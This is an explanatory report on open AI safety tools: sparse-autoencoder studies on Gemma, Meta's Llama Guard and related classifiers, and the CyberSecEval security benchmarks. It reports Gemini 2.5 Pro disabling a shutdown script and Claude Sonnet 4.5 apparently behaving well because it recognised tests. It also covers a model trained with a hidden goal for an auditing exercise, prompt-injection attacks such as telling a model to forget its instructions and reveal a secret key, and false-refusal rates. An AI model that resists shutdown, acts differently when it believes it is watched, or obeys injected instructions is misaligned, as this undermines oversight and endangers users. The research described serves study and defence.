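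The team tentatively concluded from this that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Researchers had put so much work into them because they hoped SAEs would make almost every other problem in interpretability easier. Once that looked unlikely, it was hard to justify spending a large share of the field's effort on SAEs, even if they remained useful for some things. The team still encouraged work on SAEs' known flaws and named Matryoshka training as a promising example.

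Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, says the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and made slower progress than it could have, because it measured how well SAEs copied activations. Nobody could tell from a smaller copying error what an SAE could be used for.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

Harmful intent might just have been an unlucky choice of task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly using Gemma Scope and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The tasks included telling whether a newspaper had run a headline on its front page and whether a sentence was grammatical.

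The experimenters imagined a researcher who has five standard methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, then measures it on fresh test data. The experimenters then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. This avoids a common mistake, in which someone tries dozens of SAEs, reports the one with the best test score and mistakes luck for an advantage.

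With plenty of training data, the imagined researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made learning harder, because a short list of meaningful latents should help most when the data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels. SAEs did not improve average performance under any of these conditions.

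One latent, which an automatic label described as "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences that mentioned living rooms with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. The latent was specific to English, so an examiner who trusted the label would have wrongly concluded that Gemma's concept of a living room was missing from French text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that an uneven comparison made SAE probes look better. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes do this while rival probes still used only the last token, the SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It dropped to 8.7% once the rival probes could also use the whole prompt.

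### Steering, and a reply from Denmark

Detection uses an SAE only to read activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether researchers could use one to change what Gemma writes. The group, mostly at Stanford, took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels at each of four places in the two smaller Gemma 2 models, then had another language model write texts with and without each concept.

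To test steering, the researchers gave Gemma ordinary instructions and pushed it toward a concept while it answered. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, while a fluent answer that follows the instruction but ignores the concept gets 0.

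| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest such methods. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. It beat SAEs on both tasks. Steering through activations generally did poorly, though. The only such method that scored close to fine-tuning was a new one that Wu and colleagues had designed, which scored 0.543.

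The last two rows of the table suggest that labels caused much of the trouble in detection. When the researchers ignored the label and used 144 examples to find the best latent for a concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector, but the label pointed to a different latent. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues accepted that automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, and suggested that better labels might help.

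Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, took up that suggestion in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the machine-written labels with tags people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. If a latent fired often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others, they labeled it "baseball". They then steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with the best-matching latents.

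With these labels, SAE steering scored close to what AxBench had reported for LoRA and matched it on several forums. It still scored lower than a plain request in the prompt. Filtering latents further by their effect on the model's output made only a modest difference, so latents that detected a topic well usually also steered the model toward it.

This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some Gemma Scope latents can do, but weaker evidence about the typical latent. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches that passed their filters, and they compared these with LoRA's results on a different set of concepts. Their method also needs human labels, whereas SAEs were attractive mainly because they could find concepts nobody had thought to label. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves see steering mainly as a research tool. They describe it as controlled damage to a model, which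 makes it less useful in a product.

### Near-random dictionaries that score well

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right concepts. This can be checked only if the concepts are known in advance, so the researchers invented them. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built artificial activations, each combining about 20 directions. They configured the SAEs with the total number of directions and the average number active.

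In the more realistic version, some directions appeared far more often than others. The SAEs' copies accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally take as a good sign, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. Those three included JumpReLU, which Google used in Gemma Scope, and Matryoshka, which it adopted for the second release. The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of latents active and recovered 43%.

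Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. If the same happens in real models, that is a problem for safety work, because an examiner may care most about something a model rarely represents, such as a plan to deceive its user.

The researchers trained their own SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and compared them with restricted versions. In the most successful restricted version, each latent started with a random direction and could never turn more than about 37 degrees away from it. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned real concepts, the restricted versions should do much worse. In the paper's main comparison, they did about as well. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on the accuracy of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on precise edits to a model's answers.

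The handicap is milder than it sounds. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees leaves plenty of room to learn. Training clearly achieves something, because when the researchers fixed the directions completely, a JumpReLU SAE's copy accounted for 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and editing scores also fell. But a convincing label and a good probing score are weak evidence that a latent matches a concept the model uses. The researchers present the result as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

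### Did the team choose the wrong test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of the March 2025 results that probing is a poor way to judge SAEs. Even an SAE that split every activation perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors. In his view, the experiment tested the idea that a classifier works better on new data when it is limited to a few sensible concepts, which may be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

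This objection is partly mathematical, because an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks. With enough clean labeled data, a linear probe is close to ideal, and an SAE can do better only if its restrictions reduce reliance on misleading correlations.

Another commenter in the discussion that Marks joined compared the problem to that of a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honor differs slightly from his. To predict what they will do, he needs to understand their idea of honor. Similarly, an SAE might capture Gemma's own notion of harm, which differs from the one in a benchmark. The commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict whether Gemma will refuse a request.

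Marks preferred tasks where people lack the data to isolate what they want to remove. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. If nearly all the nurses in the data are women and nearly all the professors are men, no set of examples separates gender from profession. A person can still read the labels of the latents the classifier uses and switch off the ones about gender. Marks and his colleagues had shown this working, although deleting gendered words later proved to do well on their task too.

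A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harm, so there is less reason to spend time on a method that fails at it. A small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. This reasoning seems right for someone choosing a tool, but Marks's objection still limits the scientific conclusion. The experiment is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known harm when good examples are available, but much weaker evidence about whether they can help find harms that nobody has thought of.

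SAEs have a better record at finding faults in data. Smith and colleagues discovered a flaw in their own dataset when they saw that one of the most predictive SAE latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. The team fixed the data before the final comparison, in which the linear probe still outperformed the SAEs.

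Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a fault in a dataset of human- and machine-written text. An SAE latent that fired mainly on punctuation led them to notice that the machine-written passages more often ended in a period. They later found the same fault with an ordinary probe, by checking which words in a large body of text activated it most strongly. SAEs made the fault easier to notice, partly because Neuronpedia already had the labels and example texts.

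SAEs have also helped with auditing. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs were among the tools that worked. Marks, who helped run the exercise, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. An outsider without the training data could not do this, so SAEs may be more useful to outsiders than they appear in comparisons made inside a company.

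### Why Google released Gemma Scope 2 anyway

Google DeepMind said it released Gemma Scope 2 because it hoped the suite would still be useful to the community. The announcement also linked to the team's explanation of why it had cut back SAE research.

The release fits the narrower role that the team still saw for SAEs. Google DeepMind calls SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for. One of its examples is the signals for known and unknown names that Ferrando and Obeso found with the first Gemma Scope. When researchers already have a specific question, Google DeepMind recommends building a dataset and trying simpler methods first.

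The team applied some of the lessons from the failed experiment to Gemma Scope 2. The chat versions follow the recipe recommended in its March 2025 report. The release also used a penalty of the kind the report had proposed for latents that fire on a large share of all tokens, since these are often hard to interpret. Google therefore gave outsiders better SAEs than those that had done badly in the experiment, though better training had closed only half the gap.

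The team had moved to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project now starts from a concrete safety problem, uses a measurable task to check progress, and tries the simplest method first. For example, while working through a set of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it, so they didn't need to examine the model's activations.

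Nanda (2025), the head of the team, argued for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for "this is a test" from its activations, it showed misaligned behavior in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

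A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post about the change objected that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin around a ten-year payoff. The team conceded that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already did. It also said that it had a lot of freedom to choose its work, in response to the suspicion that it simply needed to look useful to Google. Readers have only the team's word for that, but its judgment about SAEs has outside support, since people with no stake in Google's approval had reached similar results.

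### A fair public test, or an invitation to a method in decline?

The five studies differ in how close they were to Google.

| Study | SAEs tested | Google staff among the authors | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma Scope and chat-trained versions | All eight | Google |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma Scope, plus a suite for Llama | Two of five, including the senior author | MATS, a research mentoring program; a US government fellowship |
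| Wu and colleagues | Gemma Scope | None | Partly Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma Scope | None | Novo Nordisk Foundation; a Danish research center |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Their own, trained on Gemma and Llama | None | Their own institutions |

This is arguably how a sponsored tool should work. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma because ready-made SAEs existed for it, and used them to reach a conclusion their makers did not welcome. Google DeepMind then cited that result and one from Kantamneni and colleagues among its reasons for cutting back. When Jørgensen and Hansen disagreed with AxBench, they could test the same family of SAEs instead of arguing about whether a different set would have done better. Google had no say in any of this because of the tool's license and public files.

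The second reading is that Google drew outsiders toward a method its own experts were leaving. The team published Gemma Scope 2, a far larger suite, nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research and less than three weeks after advising researchers to try simpler methods first. Google DeepMind also said that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety, would switch its teaching material to the new suite. Free, well-documented tools attract users whether or not they are the best ones for the job. A newcomer who spends half a year using Gemma Scope 2 to detect a known harm would probably have learned more from a linear probe and a good dataset.

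The record from 2025 supports the first reading better. A company that wanted to keep outsiders busy with a weak method would be unlikely to publish the strongest evidence against that method, or to link to the evidence in announcing the new release. The second reading is partly persuasive in the case of students, who may take a course without reading the debate about the method.

On either reading, these studies tested Google's tool, and none of them set out to find a safety flaw in Gemma. Their most useful finding for anyone examining Gemma is that a linear probe, which an outsider can train with little compute, detects harmful requests almost perfectly. Some of the team's newer work relies on material that no open release includes, such as the transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training, which the team's researchers have searched for strange behavior.

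## What do Meta's Llama Guard and similar safety classifiers let outsiders check?

A safety classifier can screen any chatbot, open or closed, because it needs only the text of a conversation, whereas a linear probe needs the model's weights to read its activations. Meta released its classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023 and has updated it several times since. Outsiders can download it, test it and rewrite its list of harms. They have found large gaps in what it catches, but these flaws in the filter reveal little about the models it protects.

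### Purple Llama

Llama Guard was part of Purple Llama, Meta's umbrella project for open safety tools and tests. "Purple" comes from computer security, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both. The first release also included CyberSecEval, a set of security benchmarks.

Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers who build products on open models. Its *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* gives the aim as building trust in those developers. Both aims concern companies protecting a chatbot more than researchers who want to examine Llama. The partners included AMD, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks. Meta released the benchmarks under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and the classifiers under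 the community licenses it uses for the Llama models.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Meta took the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it to judge conversations. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe an input with four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
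2. A numbered list of harms, with a description of each.
3. The conversation.
4. An instruction to answer "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories.

In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the reply unsafe, under "criminal planning". Earlier moderation services did not treat checking users' messages and checking chatbots' replies as separate tasks.

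For training, the researchers took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies. Meta's red team then labeled the 13,997 resulting prompt-reply pairs. Almost 4,000 of the prompts concerned criminal planning, but only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm.

The researchers also wanted the model to follow whatever list of harm categories it receives. In some training examples, they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". Llama Guard therefore learned to label harmful text as safe when the harm is not on the list.

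Llama Guard, like other language models, computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its output always begins with the verdict, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. A reply that scores 0.3 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.2.

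Suppose a company screens 1,000 replies, of which 50 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 0.47 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful replies caught, from 60% to 90%. But the false positive rate, the share of harmless replies flagged, rises from 2% to 10%, and two out of three flags are now wrong. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flags that are correct. The higher threshold has the better F1 score here, but a service for children might reasonably choose the lower one. A company therefore needs more information than a single published F1 score.

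Inan and colleagues scored the classifiers across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Each company's classifier therefore did better on that company's own definition of harm. On ToxicChat, which came from neither company, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service scored 0.588.

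### Later versions, and the missing attack

| Tool | Released | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Six categories of harm, English text |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | Fourteen categories, eight languages, checks on the use of search and code tools |
| Prompt Guard | 2024 | Detection of attacks on a chatbot's instructions |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Text and images in one model |
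| Prompt Guard 2 | April 2025 | Fewer false alarms, and a smaller version |
| LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | Checks on an AI agent's reasoning and on the code it writes |

Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest version, since Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation still listed it as the current guard model in August 2026.

Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page reproduces Meta's own results for the classifier. In English, it caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. It caught slightly more than Llama Guard 3 in English and slightly less in the other languages.

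Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall address prompt injection, which the original Purple Llama project had almost ignored. In a prompt injection, a chatbot reads an email or web page containing someone else's instructions and follows them. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, complained in December 2023 that Purple Llama's materials mentioned it only once. They also described it incorrectly, as an attempt to get around content restrictions. Willison considered prompt injection far more important than the risks CyberSecEval measured. He guessed that Meta had said so little about it because, like everyone else, the company had no idea how to fix it.

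Prompt Guard was a small classifier with separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* entry gives a mild example of an injection, a request to recommend one product over all others. Such a request is an attack if a seller hides it in a web page, but the words look harmless. Meta found the injection label "too broad to be useful" and dropped it in version 2, which flags only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions.

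Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 21.2% for the first version. Outsiders can't repeat this test because Meta ran it on a private benchmark.

LlamaFirewall combines Prompt Guard 2 with two other checks. One uses a language model to read an agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has been diverted from the user's goal. The other scans the code an agent writes for security flaws. The first check goes beyond the usual design. The Mozilla.ai post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* points out that most guard models examine only what enters and leaves an agent. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% in Meta's tests.

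Meta had therefore answered the complaint of neglect by April 2025, but Willison's guess about a fix still looks right. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a last layer of defense, needed because no deterministic solution exists. Meta's newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, is also vulnerable without such a layer. In one test of agents listed in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), attackers succeeded 28.4% of the time, about the same as for Google's Gemma 4. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page advises companies that deploy the model to add their own guardrails.

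### A classifier that takes the user's own policy

OpenAI took the idea of an editable list further in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no general list of harms would include.

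Users can also rewrite Llama Guard's list of harm categories, but Meta trained the model on one particular list. When Inan and colleagues tested it on OpenAI's data, it scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories and a few examples. The two lists overlap heavily, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Llama Guard would handle an entirely new kind of harm. OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool, which it had trained to apply written policies by rewarding answers that matched experts' judgments.

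The visible reasoning helps an examiner tell whether a wrong verdict came from a badly worded policy or a misreading of the text. But this approach is slow and uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate.

OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million nonprofit that builds open safety tools. ROOST helped test the model and set up a community for its users. On December 8, 2025, the two organizations and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, held a hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people. OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits.

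Some hackathon participants examined the classifier itself. One project, described by Chang, Jernite and Shen in *Open Collaboration in Action*, gave it controversial statements without a policy to see which ones it would label as good. Another tested policies and prompts in languages other than English, with humanitarian aid in mind. This second project used a sponsor's event to study a question the sponsor had not answered. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, the company's language tests covered ordinary chat, which is not the model's intended use, and did not directly measure classification under a policy. *Open Collaboration in Action* does not give results for either project.

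### Outside tests across languages and harms

Other researchers have tested Llama Guard much more thoroughly. *SEALGuard* (2025) used 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 58.8% of the English prompts and 49.6% of the rest.

Language is only part of the problem, because Llama Guard 3 can also do poorly in English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared classifiers on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 50.0 out of 100 in English and an average of 46.6 across all languages. WildGuard, another open classifier, had a large gap between languages, scoring 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. One version of Qwen3Guard, also an open classifier, averaged 85.0, which shows that much higher scores were possible on the same prompts.

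Different definitions of harm probably explain much of Llama Guard's low score on RTP-LX. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports separate results for each kind of harm on a test built for languages spoken in Singapore. On Chinese text, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 66.6 for self-harm and 59.5 for violence, but 0.0 for insults, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 56.4 for insults. Llama Guard's standard list of harms covers hatred toward protected groups but has no category for ordinary insults. The zero therefore reflects what Meta asked the classifier to look for and is little evidence of how well it can recognize insults.

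A mismatch in definitions doesn't explain everything, though. *CultureGuard* (2025) also tested ordinary Llama chat models as classifiers, using the same instructions. On chatbot replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model scored 78.5, against 60.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 57.8 for Llama Guard 4. Meta's specialized classifiers did worse than a general model of similar size, at least under a list that Meta had not trained them on. The newer Llama Guard also scored lower than the older one, as it did on RTP-LX.

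Results for gpt-oss-safeguard are more encouraging in English. The smaller version had an F1 score of 97.3 on the English part of *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests whether classifiers can apply written policies in African languages. Llama Guard 3 did only modestly well. The researchers warn that high English scores do not carry over to languages with little training data.

Several of these teams had a reason to make Llama Guard look weak. *SEALGuard*, *CultureGuard* and *OpenGuardrails* each introduced a competing classifier or platform, as did *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark whose comparison includes three versions of Llama Guard. Still, anyone who doubts a result can download the same classifier and repeat the test. Meta's own figures also show that Llama Guard 4 performs much worse outside English.

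### What a classifier reveals about the model behind it

A business can use these tests to judge how far to trust a filter. A filter can keep a harmful reply from reaching a customer, but the model still produces it. Someone testing only the finished product may not be able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one with a good filter. With open weights, an examiner can run the model alone and then with the classifier, and see how much of the safety comes from each.

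An examiner can also use a classifier as an automatic grader, by sending a model thousands of prompts and counting how many replies the classifier flags. This is cheap and can point to areas that need a closer look, but the classifier's own errors can distort the count. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies in English and 1,000 in Hindi, and 100 in each language are harmful. If Llama Guard 4 performed at the average rates Meta published, it would flag 69 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones in English, or 168 in all, but only 43 harmful and 27 harmless ones in Hindi, or 70 in all. The model would wrongly appear more than twice as dangerous in English.

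Even an accurate count of harmful replies wouldn't explain why the model gave them. An examiner needs the model's activations or training data to find that out. A developer's classifier may also have some of the same blind spots as the developer's own models. For example, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, one of its chat models, so the two learned from the same text.

### Who wrote the list of harms?

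Meta wrote the first list of risks, which Inan and colleagues described as a sample not meant to cover all of them. Some of its choices were debatable. For example, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply that did not link to health resources counted as unsafe, even if it was entirely supportive.

Llama Guard 3 and 4 use a list of 13 hazards based on one from MLCommons, plus a fourteenth that Meta added, the abuse of tools that run code. Meta has less control over this list than it had over the first one, though it is an MLCommons partner and takes part in the MLCommons safety working group.

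The current list includes crimes, weapons, hate, privacy and false information about voting procedures. It has no general category for false statements, so Llama Guard should pass a harmless birth date that a chatbot invented for Wilson Brown, the nonexistent basketball player. The classifier also judges one conversation at a time, so it can't detect a flaw that appears only across many, such as worse career advice for women than for men.

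Some categories are too broad to help an examiner. In Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the rule on specialized advice prohibits all specialized medical advice, whether right or wrong. The Kenyan pharmacist in the earlier example, who wanted to find dangerous doses, would get the same label for a correct dose and a fatal one. She could replace the rule with her own, or write a detailed policy on doses for gpt-oss-safeguard, but she would still have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

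## Can a developer write the security tests its own model takes?

Meta released Llama Guard, which classifies text from any model, alongside CyberSecEval, a set of security benchmarks that test the models themselves. Meta's staff chose which risks to test, built most of the tests, ran them on Llama and competing models, and published the results. They had an obvious conflict of interest, because a low score for hacking ability makes it easier to justify releasing a model's weights. But Meta also published the test code, which let several outsiders check its work.

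| Version | Date | What it added | Models tested | Meta's main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Insecure code; help with cyberattacks | Llama 2, Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 30% of code suggestions insecure; about half of attack requests answered |
| 2 | April 2024 | Prompt injection; misuse of code tools; exploiting software flaws; false refusals | Llama 3, Code Llama, GPT and Gemini models | At least 26% of injections succeeded; most models failed the hardest exploit tests |
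| 3 | July 2024 | Phishing; AI help for human hackers; autonomous hacking | Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen 2, Mixtral and others | Llama 3 about as risky as its rivals |
| 4 | 2025 | Repairing software; analyzing malware; reading threat reports | Models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek | 5–11% of bugs repaired; 23–34% and 43–53% of questions answered correctly |

### Counting insecure code

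The main test in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) relies on the Insecure Code Detector, a program that searches code for known bad patterns without running it, a method called static analysis. Its 189 rules cover 50 insecure practices in eight programming languages. One such practice is calling strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the space available.

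Each test item goes through four steps:

1. The detector finds an insecure line in open-source code.
2. For an autocomplete item, the prompt is the ten lines before it. For an instruction item, a language model turns the surrounding code into a written request.
3. The model under test writes its own code.
4. The detector searches that code, and the model passes if no rule matches.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items and the detector flags 300 as insecure. The model's measured insecure rate is 30%, the average across Meta's first seven models, and its pass rate is 70%. Meta's researchers checked the detector by labeling 50 answers in each language by hand. They found that 96% of its flags were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. At those rates, 288 of the 300 flags would be correct and about 365 answers (288 / 0.79) would be insecure, so the true rate would be about 36%.

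An empty answer also passes, since it contains nothing insecure. To allow for this, Bhatt and colleagues also measured how closely each answer matched the original code, as a rough sign of quality. Models with higher quality scores wrote more insecure code, and the researchers suspected that more capable models also learn more insecure practices from their training data. But the original code contained the insecure line, so a safe alternative would match it less closely and score lower. This may explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it, since larger Llama 3 models later wrote more insecure code than smaller ones.

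The other test in version 1 asked models for help with cyberattacks. Security engineers wrote fragments of requests, a program combined them, and a Llama model rewrote the results into 1,000 varied prompts. The same Llama model and a smaller Code Llama model then judged whether each answer that was not an obvious refusal would help an attacker. The researchers checked 465 verdicts by hand and found that the method caught 84% of the helpful answers, and that 94% of the answers it marked as helpful were.

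### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model can score very well on a test of attack requests by refusing every question that mentions hacking, but it would then be useless to an administrator who wants to scan her own network for weak points. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones.

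Suppose two models each receive 100 requests for help with attacks and 100 harmless requests that sound suspicious. Model A refuses 95 of the attack requests and 70 of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 85 of the attack requests and 10 of the harmless ones. Model A looks safer if only the attack requests count, but its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 70%, compared with 10% for Model B. The largest Code Llama model had a false refusal rate of 70% on Meta's harmless requests, while several other models stayed below 15%.

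Filters involve the same trade-off. In Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues' *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), using Llama Guard 3 to check both requests and replies roughly halved the rate at which the largest Llama 3 helped with attacks, but raised the false refusal rate from almost nothing to 10%. When the filter checked only replies, the false refusal rate was 2%.

Version 2 also tested 15 prompt injection techniques. In a simple case, the developer tells the model to keep a secret key private, and the user tells it to forget its instructions and reveal the key. Bhatt and colleagues give inconsistent success rates: 26% to 41% in the summary, 17.1% and above in the results, and 13% to 47% in the conclusion. Another 500 prompts asked models to misuse a code interpreter, which runs the code a model writes. Models complied with 35% of these on average.

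### Google's rerun with better tools

The exploit tests in version 2 used small, randomly generated programs, so that models could not have memorized the solutions. In a buffer overflow test, the program reserves space for a certain number of characters but never checks the length of the user's text. Text that exceeds this space spills into neighboring memory and can change a number stored there. A model earns half a point for changing the number and a full point for setting it to a value within a narrow range.

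Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattacks or cyberdefense.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published a rerun of two groups of these tests. They thought Meta's conditions were unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to reply with the attack text alone, without writing out any reasoning or trying the text first. Human security researchers, by contrast, form a guess, test it and correct it.

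Google's system, called Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could have up to 16 steps, and an automatic check showed whether the attack had worked. The model could also make up to 20 separate attempts. GPT-4 Turbo's scores changed as follows:

| Conditions | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
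|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published result | 0.05 | 0.16 | Not tested |
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Google's memory corruption results also used a more reliable way of detecting crashes, which explains why the score doubled even with Meta's prompt and a single attempt. The tools accounted for most of the improvement on buffer overflows, where one attempt with them did far better than twenty without. On memory corruption, the model needed both the tools and the extra attempts.

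The last column shows the scores after correcting a flaw in Meta's test. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs would crash if the user typed an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended weakness. Removing this shortcut lowered the best score from 0.76 to 0.55. Meta also did not mention in its prompt for the buffer overflow tests that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding a sentence to explain this raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

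A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, or because it had a confusing prompt, missing tools or too few attempts, so a low score is better read as a minimum estimate of its ability. This matters especially for open weights, because an attacker with a private copy can add tools, train the model further and try as many times as the computing budget allows. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, describes in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* large gains on private challenges where success had stayed near zero, as newer models worked with better supporting software. The insecure-code test has less of this problem, since many programmers do make a single plain request and accept the answer.

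Glazunov and Brand did not think 2024 models were ready to do a security researcher's job. They disagreed mainly with how Meta had measured progress. They worked for one of Meta's competitors, but anyone could repeat the comparison on Meta's published tests.

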